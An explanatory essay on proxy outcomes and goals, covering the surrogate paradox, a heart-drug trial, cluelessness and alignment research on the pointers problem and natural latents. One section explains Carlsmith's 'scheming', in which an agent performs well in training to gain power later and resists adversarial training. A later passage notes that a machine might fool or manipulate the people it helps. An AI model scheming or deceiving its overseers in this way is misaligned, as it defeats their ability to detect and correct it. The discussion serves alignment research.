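A hidden common cause of a proxy and an outcome can make the proxy misleading, even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this could happen to a subscription service that uses weekly hours of use as a proxy for retention. Suppose 800 of its 1,000 customers are loyal and 200 are close to leaving, but the company cannot tell them apart. A redesign leads the loyal customers to spend two more hours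 a week on the service and the others to spend half an hour less, so average use rises by 1.5 hours. The loyal customers would have stayed anyway, and a few of the others now leave, so the company loses subscribers while its proxy improves. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops an alternative method for data with hidden causes of this kind.

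An imperfect proxy can still be worth using if the agent makes many small decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the company would gain more from running many short tests than from measuring long-term effects directly. Short tests sometimes give the wrong answer, but they let the company try more ideas. A government making one irreversible decision can't offset a mistake with later tests.

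### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers (ventricular ectopy). These beats were a sign of a higher risk of sudden death, and several drugs could suppress them, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so anyone who used those beats as a proxy for the risk of death would have expected the drugs to help.

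The trial stopped using two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. The report on these two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the deaths after an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
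| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients taking the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients taking the placebo, and most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

More proxies might not have helped. The two groups did not differ in fainting, non-fatal heart attacks, heart failure, the need for a pacemaker, or non-fatal episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rapid rhythm. An index that combined all of these with the extra beats would still have favoured the drugs. According to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990), the drug companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of so serious an effect either. Doctors can hardly recognise such harm without a placebo group, because some heart patients die whatever they take.

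The following diagram shows one way extra beats could predict death without being a valid proxy for it. The arrows run from causes to effects.

```
damaged heart  --->  extra beats  <---  drug
      |                                  |
      +---------->    death    <---------+
```

In this diagram, a damaged heart causes both extra beats and death. Suppose that of 500 patients with badly damaged hearts, all have frequent extra beats and 100 die, while of 500 patients with mild damage, none have frequent extra beats and 10 die. Frequent extra beats are an excellent predictor of death, since patients who have them are ten times as likely to die. A drug that removes the beats from the first 500 patients does not repair the damage, so the same 100 die. If the drug also kills 25 of the other patients in this group, deaths rise to 125 even though the proxy indicates complete success.

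The drug's direct effect on death violates Prentice's first condition, because patients with the same heartbeat record have different risks depending on whether they took the drug. Records from before the drug existed could not reveal this effect, however many patients they covered, because they show how often people with extra beats die when nobody interferes with the beats.

In 1996, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, argued that a treatment's effect on a surrogate has to predict its effect on the clinical outcome reliably. Their diagrams, which the National Academies' *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011) reproduces, show four ways for a surrogate to fail:

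- The surrogate is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome.
- The disease causes harm along several paths, and the treatment affects only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment works along a path that does not include the surrogate, or the surrogate is insensitive to its effect.
- The treatment has effects of its own that are independent of the disease process.

The first two could explain why the heart drugs helped less than hoped, but not, by themselves, the extra deaths. The drugs must also have done harm, either by suppressing the beats or in some other way. According to the trial report, the mechanism was unknown, so the diagram shows only a possible explanation. The randomised comparison did not depend on that explanation, because it measured deaths directly.

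### Forecasting beyond a lifetime

Researchers found the harm in the arrhythmia trial because the outcome took only months. Nobody can run such a trial on an outcome two centuries away, so an agent who cares about it has to rely on a forecast. The accuracy of such forecasts is also hard to measure. Someone who makes a fifty-year forecast at thirty will be eighty before anyone can score it, and nobody can score a forecast about the year 2200 until then.

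A method's success at predicting outcomes over shorter periods is a proxy for its success over longer ones, and using it that way requires a separate assumption that the two are comparable. The GAIN index shows that a year and a half of data can sometimes predict an average over nine years, part of which had already passed. This is weak evidence about predictions over a century, because the kinds of work people do and the records governments keep may change in that time.

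A forecast's accuracy should also depend on how slowly its subject changes. Suppose conditions in neighbouring decades have a correlation of 0.9, and earlier decades add no further information. The correlation falls to 0.59 over fifty years and 0.12 over two hundred. If the correlation between neighbouring decades is 0.999, it is still 0.98 after two hundred years. A forecast that an extinct species will remain extinct may therefore be much safer than a forecast of next decade's employment rate. Someone who wants to affect the distant future thus has a reason to look for changes that last.

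A weak forecast can still guide a choice if it gives one action a higher expected value than another. Some philosophers doubt that people can forecast distant outcomes even this well.

### Cluelessness

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, examines the worry that nobody can have the faintest idea which of two acts will have better consequences. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Which act has better consequences depends on all the consequences, throughout all time.
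2. Even a trivial act has countless consequences that nobody can foresee, and many of them are large.
3. These consequences do not fade away over time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out almost exactly.
4. They are therefore about as likely to reverse a judgment based on the foreseeable consequences as to leave it standing.
5. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will have better consequences than another.

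Greaves supports the second premise with an example. A man stops to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys home, which delays or speeds up other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds is very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, lives a different life and may have different descendants. The differences between the two possible children's lives will probably matter more than whether the old lady got help crossing the road.

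The same example supports half of the third premise, since the number of people affected grows with each generation. Greaves supports the other half with the theory of random walks. If unforeseen effects are each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of their number. Ten thousand such effects have an average net size of about 80 units. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, it has about a 50.4 per cent chance of making the world better overall.

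Greaves accepts this conclusion about which act will in fact turn out better, but denies that it makes consequences useless as a guide. In the calculation above, the ten thousand effects almost certainly will not cancel out, but their expected value is exactly zero. Helping the old lady therefore has an expected value of one unit, even though it is almost as likely to make the world worse as better. We can imagine countless stories in which helping her leads to the birth of a murderous dictator, but each has an equally plausible counterpart in which *not* helping her does. Someone who gives both stories the same probability can ignore them when comparing the two acts.

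James Lenman objects that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could divide the possibilities into red and not red and give red a probability of one half, or list ten colours and give red a probability of one tenth.

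Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted principle. Medical researchers rely on something similar when they start with no preference among hypotheses, and few people would see that as a reason to ignore their doctors. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but thinks it clearly applies to stories that match as closely as the two about the dictator.

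### When the effects do not cancel

The reply fails when someone has some reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, other reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, the charity Alice gave money to. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it prevents the deaths of young children at a low cost, and their standard calculation includes little else.

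Preventing a child's death also affects the size of the population, directly and through the child's descendants. Lower child mortality may also change how many children other families have. Greaves thinks these effects could together be much larger than the benefit to the child, and that there are serious arguments both for and against a larger population being good. Separately, Emily Clough worries that foreign funding for health services makes governments less likely to provide good services themselves. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, the arguments for and against these claims are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference gives no reason to treat them as equally strong.

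If "good done per dollar" means all the good that a donation ever does, then the evaluators are using child deaths prevented as a proxy for it. The proxy does not capture effects that come through population growth or political change. In simple cases, an agent has no reason to think that such effects favour either act. In complex cases, the agent has reasons to think they matter but does not know which act they favour.

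One possible response is that people should simply settle on a probability for each possibility and calculate as usual. Greaves thinks this may turn out to be right, but she explores the alternative that a person in this position should have a whole set of probability distributions. Suppose a donation has an expected value of +10 under one distribution and −5 under another, while keeping the money is worth 0 under both. She considers three rules:

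- A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative is better under every distribution, so it permits both donating and keeping the money.
- A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative is better under any distribution, so it permits neither.
- A third rule makes it indeterminate whether each act is permissible, because the distributions disagree.

Greaves finds the third the most promising account of why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under the liberal rule, a donor could pick either act as calmly as someone choosing between two equally good meals. But she points out that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. The discomfort people feel about charity may therefore be excessive or have some other source.

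*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If so, helping an old lady across the road may be no easier to justify by its consequences than giving to charity.

How far this affects an agent depends on its goal. Alice wants someone to survive malaria, and the argument doesn't make bednets less likely to achieve that. If she also wants the whole future to go better, the evidence that bednets prevent malaria covers only a small part of that goal. She can then be fairly confident of serving the first goal while remaining clueless about the second.

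### Goals that reach beyond training

People who care about the distant future usually know that they do, and have to find a proxy for it. With artificial agents, the proxy can come first. Developers reward an agent for short-term results, and the agent may then come to care about long-term ones.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually divide training into episodes, such as single games or tasks. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward within an episode. Events after the reward is final cannot affect it, so training cannot favour a goal *because* of its good results later. An agent that acquires a goal about later outcomes must have done so by generalisation, or because the goal helped it earn reward within the episode. Developers could wait to judge the agent's work until its consequences were known, but this would only make the episode longer.

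Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes two concepts of an episode. The intuitive episode is the unit that developers have in mind, such as one conversation. The incentivised episode is the period over which training gives the agent an incentive to produce results. If an agent's behaviour in one conversation raises its reward in the next, and training strengthens that behaviour as a result, the incentivised episode is longer than a conversation. A goal that seems to extend beyond the episode may then be one that training rewarded directly.

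Carlsmith also distinguishes two sources of beyond-episode goals. Some could arise independently of any strategy for handling training. An agent that earns reward for growing tomatoes might come to value tomatoes in general, because nothing taught it to stop caring when the episode ended. Others could arise because they give the agent a reason to do well in training. He calls it "scheming" when an agent performs well in training to gain power later. He argues that if good performance is an effective way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate it.

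Imagine an agent that manages a greenhouse for a simulated month and earns one unit of reward for each kilogram it harvests. On the last day, it can strip the plants for 10 kilograms, which kills them, or pick 9 kilograms and leave plants that would yield another 20 the following month. The choice depends on what the agent wants and what it understands about training:

| Agent | Choice | Reward |
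|---|---|---|
| Wants only the reward for this episode | Strips the plants | 10 |
| Wants tomatoes at any time and ignores training | Leaves the plants | 9 |
| Wants tomatoes at any time and expects a high reward to win it control of real greenhouses | Strips the plants | 10 |

Training works against the second agent's goal, since acting on it loses a unit of reward, but it does not distinguish the first agent from the third. Developers could try adversarial training, which Carlsmith discusses as a way to counter beyond-episode goals. They might repeatedly tempt the agent to give up reward now for a benefit later, and train it not to. This should weaken the second agent's goal further, but the third would resist every temptation for the sake of the greenhouses it expects to control.

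Carlsmith's analysis gives reasons to think that training could produce such agents, but an agent's high rewards cannot show whether it has. An experiment would need a choice in which the first and third agents behave differently. For example, developers could convince the agent that training is over and that nothing it does now will affect how much control it gets. The first agent would still strip the plants, while the third would have no reason to sacrifice next month's tomatoes. If an agent left the plants alone, that would be good evidence that it cared about what happened after the episode. Stripping them would be weaker evidence that it didn't, because an agent with a long-term goal might suspect that training was still going on.

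## What a goal about an inferred thing refers to

Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy assumes there is a fact about the friend's happiness, whether or not anyone ever learns it. Expected utility calculations need the same assumption, because they average over the possible values of a hidden variable as if one of them were the true one. The assumption is easy to accept for a missing friend but much harder for a ghost. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* asks what would make the assumption true in either case.

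### The argument

Wentworth treats a person as an agent that maximises expected utility using a model of the world, then asks what the inputs to the utility function are. His argument has four steps:

1. A person's values take latent variables, such as other people's feelings, as inputs.
2. People want these things to be a certain way in fact, and would not settle for estimating that they are.
3. A latent variable is defined only within a model that contains it.
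4. So to say that someone's values are actually satisfied, we need a correspondence between the variables in that person's model and something outside it.

A latent variable feels to the person like a pointer to a real thing. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, the variable points to in the world or in another agent's model. Wentworth adds that it is unclear what it means for the variable to "correspond" to something there.

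The first premise rules out complete physical descriptions of the world as the inputs, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The second rules out the person's own estimates. Hibbard's agent matches its designer's description to a model it has learned, which requires a designer who already knows what the description should match.

The third premise is the most open to dispute, but it has support from statistics. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who wrote in 1984 that latent variables "will never be anything more than is contained in the observed variables". On his view, if psychologists define verbal ability as whatever certain tests have in common, the term is shorthand for correlations between test scores. He still thought such variables could be extremely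 helpful.

Most of the variables that a person's values depend on never come to mind. Suppose utility is a sum with one term for each person alive, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + ... If a decision affects only the third person, the agent can make it using f(X₃) without working out the other terms. Someone can therefore care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever having thought of him. The correspondence has to cover such people too, so it can't be limited to what the agent has thought about.

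### Trees, smiles and ghosts

Trees are the easiest case. Wentworth points out that the concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, and that examining one tree probably tells an observer something about others. An alien with a radically different model of the world could discover the same pattern, because using the pattern improves anyone's predictions. The alien might distinguish trees from large shrubs differently, but it could still help someone who wanted a forest to survive.

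A smile that might be a grimace is a harder case. A smile and a grimace can look the same in a photograph, but they differ in what the person does next and in what she tells a close friend. Her happiness therefore also helps predict what she will do and say. But it may correspond to several things, such as a state of her brain, a tendency to behave in certain ways, or a feeling. These normally occur together, so a friend who wants her to be happy doesn't need to distinguish them. If one ever occurred without the others, the friend's wish might not determine which of them it had been about, and more evidence about her brain or behaviour would not settle this.

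With ghosts, there is probably nothing for the variable to correspond to. One reader of Wentworth's post replied that this is harmless, since a person can want ghosts to be happy *if* there are any. That works for some versions of the wish:

| What the believer wants to maximise | Its value if there are no ghosts |
|---|---|
| Total happiness of all ghosts | 0 |
| Average happiness of ghosts | 0/0, which is undefined |
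| Minus the number of unhappy ghosts | 0, the highest possible value |

The believer already has everything they wanted under the third version but nothing under the first. They could have had a great deal under the first if happy ghosts had existed. A believer who is certain that thousands of ghosts exist may never have had a reason to choose between these versions.

### Reference through causal contact

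Externalists about meaning would reject the third premise, because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In 1750, before anyone knew the composition of either liquid, a person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about "water". Putnam held that they were talking about different liquids, because each had been drinking and washing in a different one.

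If he is right, a goal can be about a real thing that the agent's model describes badly. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy may have forgotten his age and be wrong about his character. The hope is still about that friend, because past contact with him determines whom the variable in the person's model represents.

Nobody has had contact with a ghost, though something caused people to believe in them, perhaps creaking stairs, dreams or stories. An externalist would more naturally say that the word "ghost" refers to nothing than that it refers to those causes. If it referred to them, a wish for ghosts to be happy would partly be a wish about stairs, which no believer would accept. Saying that the word refers to nothing explains why the goal has no object, but it doesn't tell the believer, or anyone trying to help, what to do next.

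Causal contact does not fully settle reference, even for things that exist. A person who points at a tree is in contact with its bark, the whole tree and a member of a species, so contact alone does not determine which of these the person means. A father who wants to provide for his great-grandchildren has had no contact with them and can pick them out only by description. A helper that knows what fixes reference but has a different model would still have to work out which of its own variables represents the missing friend.

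*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* instead treats the meaning of a sentence as something within an agent's model, then looks for conditions under which two models can agree on it. An externalist would think this leaves out the world the models are supposed to be about.

### Variables as tools and as commitments

Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up, also titled *The Pointers Problem*, separates several difficulties that readers had confused. One is that people cannot evaluate whole worlds, so it is unclear what it would mean to evaluate their own values more precisely. Another is that behaviour does not determine values. A third is that a machine that is uncertain about people's values may have a reason to manipulate them. Demski takes Wentworth's post to be mainly about a fourth difficulty, which he calls ontology mismatch. A helper's ontology, the set of things in its model of the world,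 may lack the things a person cares about.

Demski's example is depression. Suppose five symptoms, such as poor sleep and low mood, tend to occur together. One model links every pair of symptoms, which takes ten links. Another adds a sixth variable, depression, and links it to each symptom, which takes only five. The second model is simpler, and people usually talk as if it were true. But according to Demski, many psychologists believe that the symptoms reinforce one another directly, with no single condition causing them all.

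People can use a variable because it makes predictions easier, or because they believe it refers to something that exists. They may adopt it as a practical tool and then come to care about its value as if the variable were a real thing. Depression illustrates the problem better than ghosts do, because a person who wants to end depression would not give up that goal on learning that the symptoms form a network.

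Now suppose people could not understand the network, and a machine that understood it had no variable for depression. Demski considers how the machine could help them. Convincing people that depression had been cured would only change their estimates, and if the machine adopted their simpler model, its treatments would be worse. Wentworth would translate depression into whatever best corresponds to it in the machine's model. Demski thinks this is nearly right, but there may be no good translation, and a helper should then recognise this instead of acting on the least bad one.

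Demski suggests looking at the problem from the point of view of the person being helped. A patient might trust an eminent psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed he is more than his own. In the same way, people could come to believe that a machine tracks depression better than they do, even if they could not follow its reasoning. Demski proposes that machines should pursue people's values using models that, *in people's own judgment*, track the things they care about. The machine's estimate has to correlate with the true level of depression, as people conceive of it. If it only had to agree with people's estimates, the machine could succeed by fooling them.

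In a comment, Wentworth wrote that he had reached a similar position. The proposal makes people the judges of what counts as a better model. Demski accepts this because a hidden variable may not objectively exist, in which case nothing else could settle how accurate an estimate of it is. But relying on people in this way also means the machine's help will be no better than their judgment of which models to trust.

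### Objections in the comments

In response to Wentworth's original post, Demski argued that a machine helping a person should adopt that person's prior beliefs as well as their values. If the machine believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person does not trust that belief, its plans may look foolish to the person even if it has their utility function exactly right. Starting from the person's prior need not keep the machine ignorant, because if the person would trust the machine's way of learning from data, a machine with that prior would trust it too. Wentworth agreed that people's own views should matter where the correspondence fails, but he still expected a general method to find the correspondence in most cases.

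Another reader doubted that the problem would remain with advanced machines, since they would understand English well enough for a person to identify the right variable by describing it. Wentworth replied that designers need more than a machine that understands them. Suppose they train a machine to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The machine may know exactly what the person intends and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

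The reader answered that this was a different problem. Two beings could talk until they shared a concept of human happiness, and one of them might still not care about it. This seems right about reference, since the two would then agree about what human happiness is. But it doesn't help with ghosts, because even perfect communication would establish only what the believer imagines.

### When a belief holds up a way of life

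Arguably, a person who learns there are no ghosts should stop worrying about them. Demski first makes the case harder by imagining a society whose members try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of doing so. This still need not be a problem if a person's beliefs already determine how they would change on learning the truth, because a helper could infer what they would want after learning it and act on that.

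In the final version, the person does not trust their own reaction. They would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but from where they stand now they have no confidence that it would be good. Demski describes three ways they might react:

- They keep their values and drop the explanations, so they still think lying is wrong.
- They drop every value that they had explained by ghosts, and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing.
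- They keep some of those values and drop others, perhaps by asking what they would have valued if they had never believed in ghosts.

The person already knows that there are no ghosts, so no fact about ghosts could help them choose between these. Demski concludes that the person needs philosophical help, and he regards this as the essence of ontology mismatch.

One commenter found the case contrived, because most of a person's values do not depend on any single variable. Someone who stops believing in ghosts would still protect their family for other reasons. Another commenter suggested that people who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in or because they like the smell, so some of what they value could survive. These replies give reasons to think a total collapse of values is less likely. They apply less well to depression or happiness, where a person may care about the variable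 itself and have no other reasons for acting.

### Moving a utility function to a new model

An agent can face the same problem alone if it replaces its own model of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). His example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, which would leave it unable to evaluate any state. A utility function based on observations would avoid the crisis, since the possible observations stay the same, but de Blanc wants the agent's goal to concern the world itself.

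His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one, then apply the old utility function. The translation φ can be uncertain. If a new state s corresponds to several old states r, each with probability φ(r | s), then

new utility of s = Σ_r φ(r | s) · U(r)

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a second translation, ψ, from the old model to the new one. A good pair lets the agent use either model to simulate the other. It can start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should work in the other direction, and both models should give similar predictions of what the agent will see. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates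 another. His program gradually adjusts φ and ψ to reduce the total divergence.

He tests this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers the corridor has five squares. The first two columns of this table give the best translation from ten runs of the program. The last two show the result of applying it to de Blanc's goal and to a different one.

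| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the procedure gives the intuitive answer that the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor. This works because the agent can see when it is at an end, so the ends of the two corridors match almost perfectly.

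Old square 2 has no such counterpart. An agent that wanted to stand there would now count the middle square as half a success, although it had no preference about a middle square before. The match is also poor by the procedure's own standard. An agent that starts in the middle and moves right will reach square 4, but predicting this move through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only about 0.36, and the right end a probability of about 0.5.

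Mathematics alone is not enough to determine whether even the right end is the correct goal. In the old corridor, the right-hand square was both the end and the fourth square from the left. If the agent wanted to stand there because someone had buried a treasure three steps from the left end, it should now go to square 4. De Blanc allows that standing one step short of the end might be defensible, though he thinks this stretches plausibility. His procedure uses only how states behave, without accounting for why the agent wants them.

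The procedure is most arbitrary when two states in the old model behave identically. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose the old model contains one state in which the Flying Spaghetti Monster is content and another in which it is not, and the two lead to the same observations whatever the agent does. Any translation then gets the same score as one that swaps these two states. An agent that cared about the monster could end up with its preference reversed, depending on where the program started. A goal about the difference between two states can be translated from structure alone only if that difference affects something else in the model.

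De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and he meant it as a first attempt at the question. It covers only models with a finite number of states and is impractical for large ones. The program also reached different solutions from different starting values.

In a review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy noted how similar the two problems are and outlined another approach. The agent begins with a deliberately vague model that defines what its rewards are about. Each more detailed hypothesis comes with its own map into the vague model, so the agent can evaluate a new theory as soon as it considers one and doesn't need to search for a translation after the crisis. But the vague model never changes, so from the start it has to accommodate every world the agent might turn out to inhabit. Kosoy left open what such an agent could be sure of learning when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

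### Natural latents

De Blanc matches whole models, which requires knowing both. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) asks when an agent can be certain that the information in one of its latent variables is also in another agent's model, without knowing that model.

A post also titled *Natural Latents* has a helpful example. An artist draws random green and purple lines. She copies the picture without the purple lines and sends the copy to a second artist, who adds random purple lines of his own. The finished pictures, X₁ and X₂, have only their green lines in common. Let the latent variable Λ be the pattern of green lines. It satisfies two conditions:

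- **Mediation.** The pictures are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once an observer knows the green lines, seeing one picture gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Each picture is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). An observer can read off the green lines from either one.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any reasonably large part of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and the detailed states of distant parts are roughly independent once the temperature is known.

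Their theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and whose latent variables both satisfy mediation. An agent can be sure that its variable is a function of the other agent's variable, whatever that variable is, if and only if its own variable also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" half of the theorem holds because any variable that makes the two pictures independent must contain everything they share. Another observer might use the whole first picture as a latent variable, purple lines included, and one could still recover the green lines by ignoring the purple. The "only if" half holds because the other observer could have used either picture as the latent variable, since a picture that is already fully known provides no further information about the other. A variable that is recoverable from every permitted choice must therefore be recoverable from each picture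 separately, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that any two natural latents for the same pair of observables contain the same information.

The theorem holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met. In a worked example, an observer tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, then another thousand, and notes which side came up more often in the first batch. She initially considers every bias equally likely. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so seeing it alone would leave her with only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with one bit for a fair toss. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's exact bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

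This partly explains why a person and an alien could agree about trees. If each visible part of a tree indicates what kind of thing the tree is, and knowing the kind accounts for what the parts have in common, then an alien who also explains what they have in common must have the same information somewhere in its model.

### What the theorem leaves out

A natural latent may not exist. In two rolls of a die with unknown bias, the bias explains why one roll is informative about the other, but neither roll reveals the bias. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the bias is an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, because each batch gives a good estimate of it. Similarly, one photograph may not reveal whether a person is happy, but a month spent with her might. Her happiness could then be an approximate natural latent over two separate months, unless she hides her feelings well.

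Untestable goals fail the redundancy condition completely. If nothing an agent could observe depends on whether ghosts are happy, no observation determines it, and the theorem does not guarantee that the variable appears in anyone else's model. The theorem also does not cover a believer who expects evidence, such as footsteps at night, because the believer and a sceptic make different predictions about the footsteps.

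Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem establishes only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. In a forum comment, Adragna objects that there may be far too many candidates. Given ten dogs, one could look for what they all share, what the grey three-legged ones share, and so on for each of the 1,023 possible groups. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that natural latents are equivalent when they concern the same observables, but it shows that whether agents' latents match depends heavily on which observables they choose to compare.

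The theorem also contains no utility function, so it does not establish that the things people value are natural latents, or that an agent that can represent a thing will care about it. And a translation good enough for prediction may be too poor for pursuing a goal. Suppose one smile in a thousand is a grimace, and the other agent's model does not distinguish the two. The translation then loses only about 0.011 bits, less than a fifth of the uncertainty that the second batch of tosses left about the first. But if that agent tries to produce smiles, and grimaces are easier to produce, it could end up producing mostly grimaces.

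The examples in this research are also mostly simpler than the things people care about. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for relying on gases, dogs and trees and very rarely covering fuzzy concepts such as friendship or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, and cites the pointers problem when raising the possibility that some things people value do not exist. One commenter doubted that even "chair" would pass, since stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats may have little in common except that one person can sit on them. They would then be united by a human purpose, which an alien that never sat down might have no reason to notice.

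Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics is still the most precise account of when such a correspondence must exist. A 2025 update to *The Plan*, which describes their research programme, suggests that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous start on the problem so far, but says the pair's main focus has shifted. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes*, a survey posted in August 2026, places the pointers problem within the wider problem of learning human values. It lists whether a goal survives when an agent rebuilds its model of the world as an open question. It treats who or what values apply to as a separate question, on which it found little research. The survey warns that such gaps may reflect differences in terminology or classification errors, so they are weak evidence of neglect.

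### Goals as models

All these approaches begin with a utility function and try to find its inputs. *On Goal-Models* questions that starting point. It suggests that a goal is the same kind of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. A utility function has to give a number to every possible state, so in practice it uses simple features, such as how much each person consumes. The post calls this "global but shallow". It calls goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how the parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral would be than another.

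A commenter connects this idea to ontological crises. If a goal includes how its parts are related and why they matter, an agent that loses one part still has a basis for rebuilding the goal. The agent in de Blanc's corridor would know whether it wanted the end of the corridor or the treasure. Demski's ancestor-worshippers might find that their concern for ghosts was partly gratitude to people who had really lived, which they could still express by caring for the graves or telling their children the truth about those people. A utility function that recorded only the happiness of ghosts would not include these relations or reasons.

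The post describes the idea as still undeveloped, and nobody has yet formalized it mathematically, as de Blanc did with his translations. A goal-model could also contain mistakes of its own. If the ancestor-worshippers' only reason for honesty was that ghosts punish liars, a fuller account of their goal would show them what they had lost but give them nothing to replace it.

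## Inferring unobservable goals from behaviour

An observer who wants to help someone has to find out what that person wants, but watching what the person does may not be enough. People act on their estimates of hidden facts, and different goals can make the same actions look best. This can happen even if the person is perfectly rational and the observer knows all their beliefs and sees every choice they make.

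### Goals that produce the same choices

Let U₁ and U₂ be two utility functions whose values may depend on hidden states. Suppose that their expected values are equal after every complete history h the agent could have:

E[U₁ | h] = E[U₂ | h]

Now take any policy π, and let P_π(h) be the probability of history h under that policy. Then

V₁(π) = Σ_h P_π(h) · E[U₁ | h] = Σ_h P_π(h) · E[U₂ | h] = V₂(π)

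The first and last steps use the law of total expectation, which also justified replacing a hidden reward with its effective reward. The middle step substitutes one expected value for the other. Every policy therefore has the same score under both functions, so a policy that is best under one is also best under the other. The two goals are behaviourally equivalent, so no record of the agent's choices can show which one it has.

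The expected values need not even be equal. If they differ by the same constant after every history, the ranking of policies doesn't change.

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin inside a sealed box. Three agents each believe there is a 0.7 chance it landed heads, and none of them will ever see or affect it. All three like apples. The first also gains 1 unit of utility if the coin shows heads, the second gains 1 if it shows tails, and the third doesn't care about the coin. Whatever they do, the coin adds 0.7 to the first agent's expected utility, 0.3 to the second's and nothing to the third's, so they will make exactly the same choices about apples and everything else.

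They still want different things. If the box had a lever that turned the coin over, the agent who wanted tails would pull it, the agent who wanted heads would pay to stop anyone pulling it, and the third would do neither.

An agent's behaviour may also fail to reveal a goal it acts on every day if that goal depends on a hidden coin flip. Suppose an agent values each apple at 2 if a fair coin landed heads and at 0 if it landed tails. If it never learns the result, it will choose like an agent that values each apple at 1.

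Wentworth's example in *The Pointers Problem* is the happiness of people one will never meet. If nothing a person does will significantly affect a stranger, she would make the same choices whether she wished the stranger well or ill, so her choices cannot show how much she values the stranger's happiness. Wentworth adds that behaviour depends on a person's estimates of hidden variables, so it cannot reveal how she would value the difference between an estimate and the truth.

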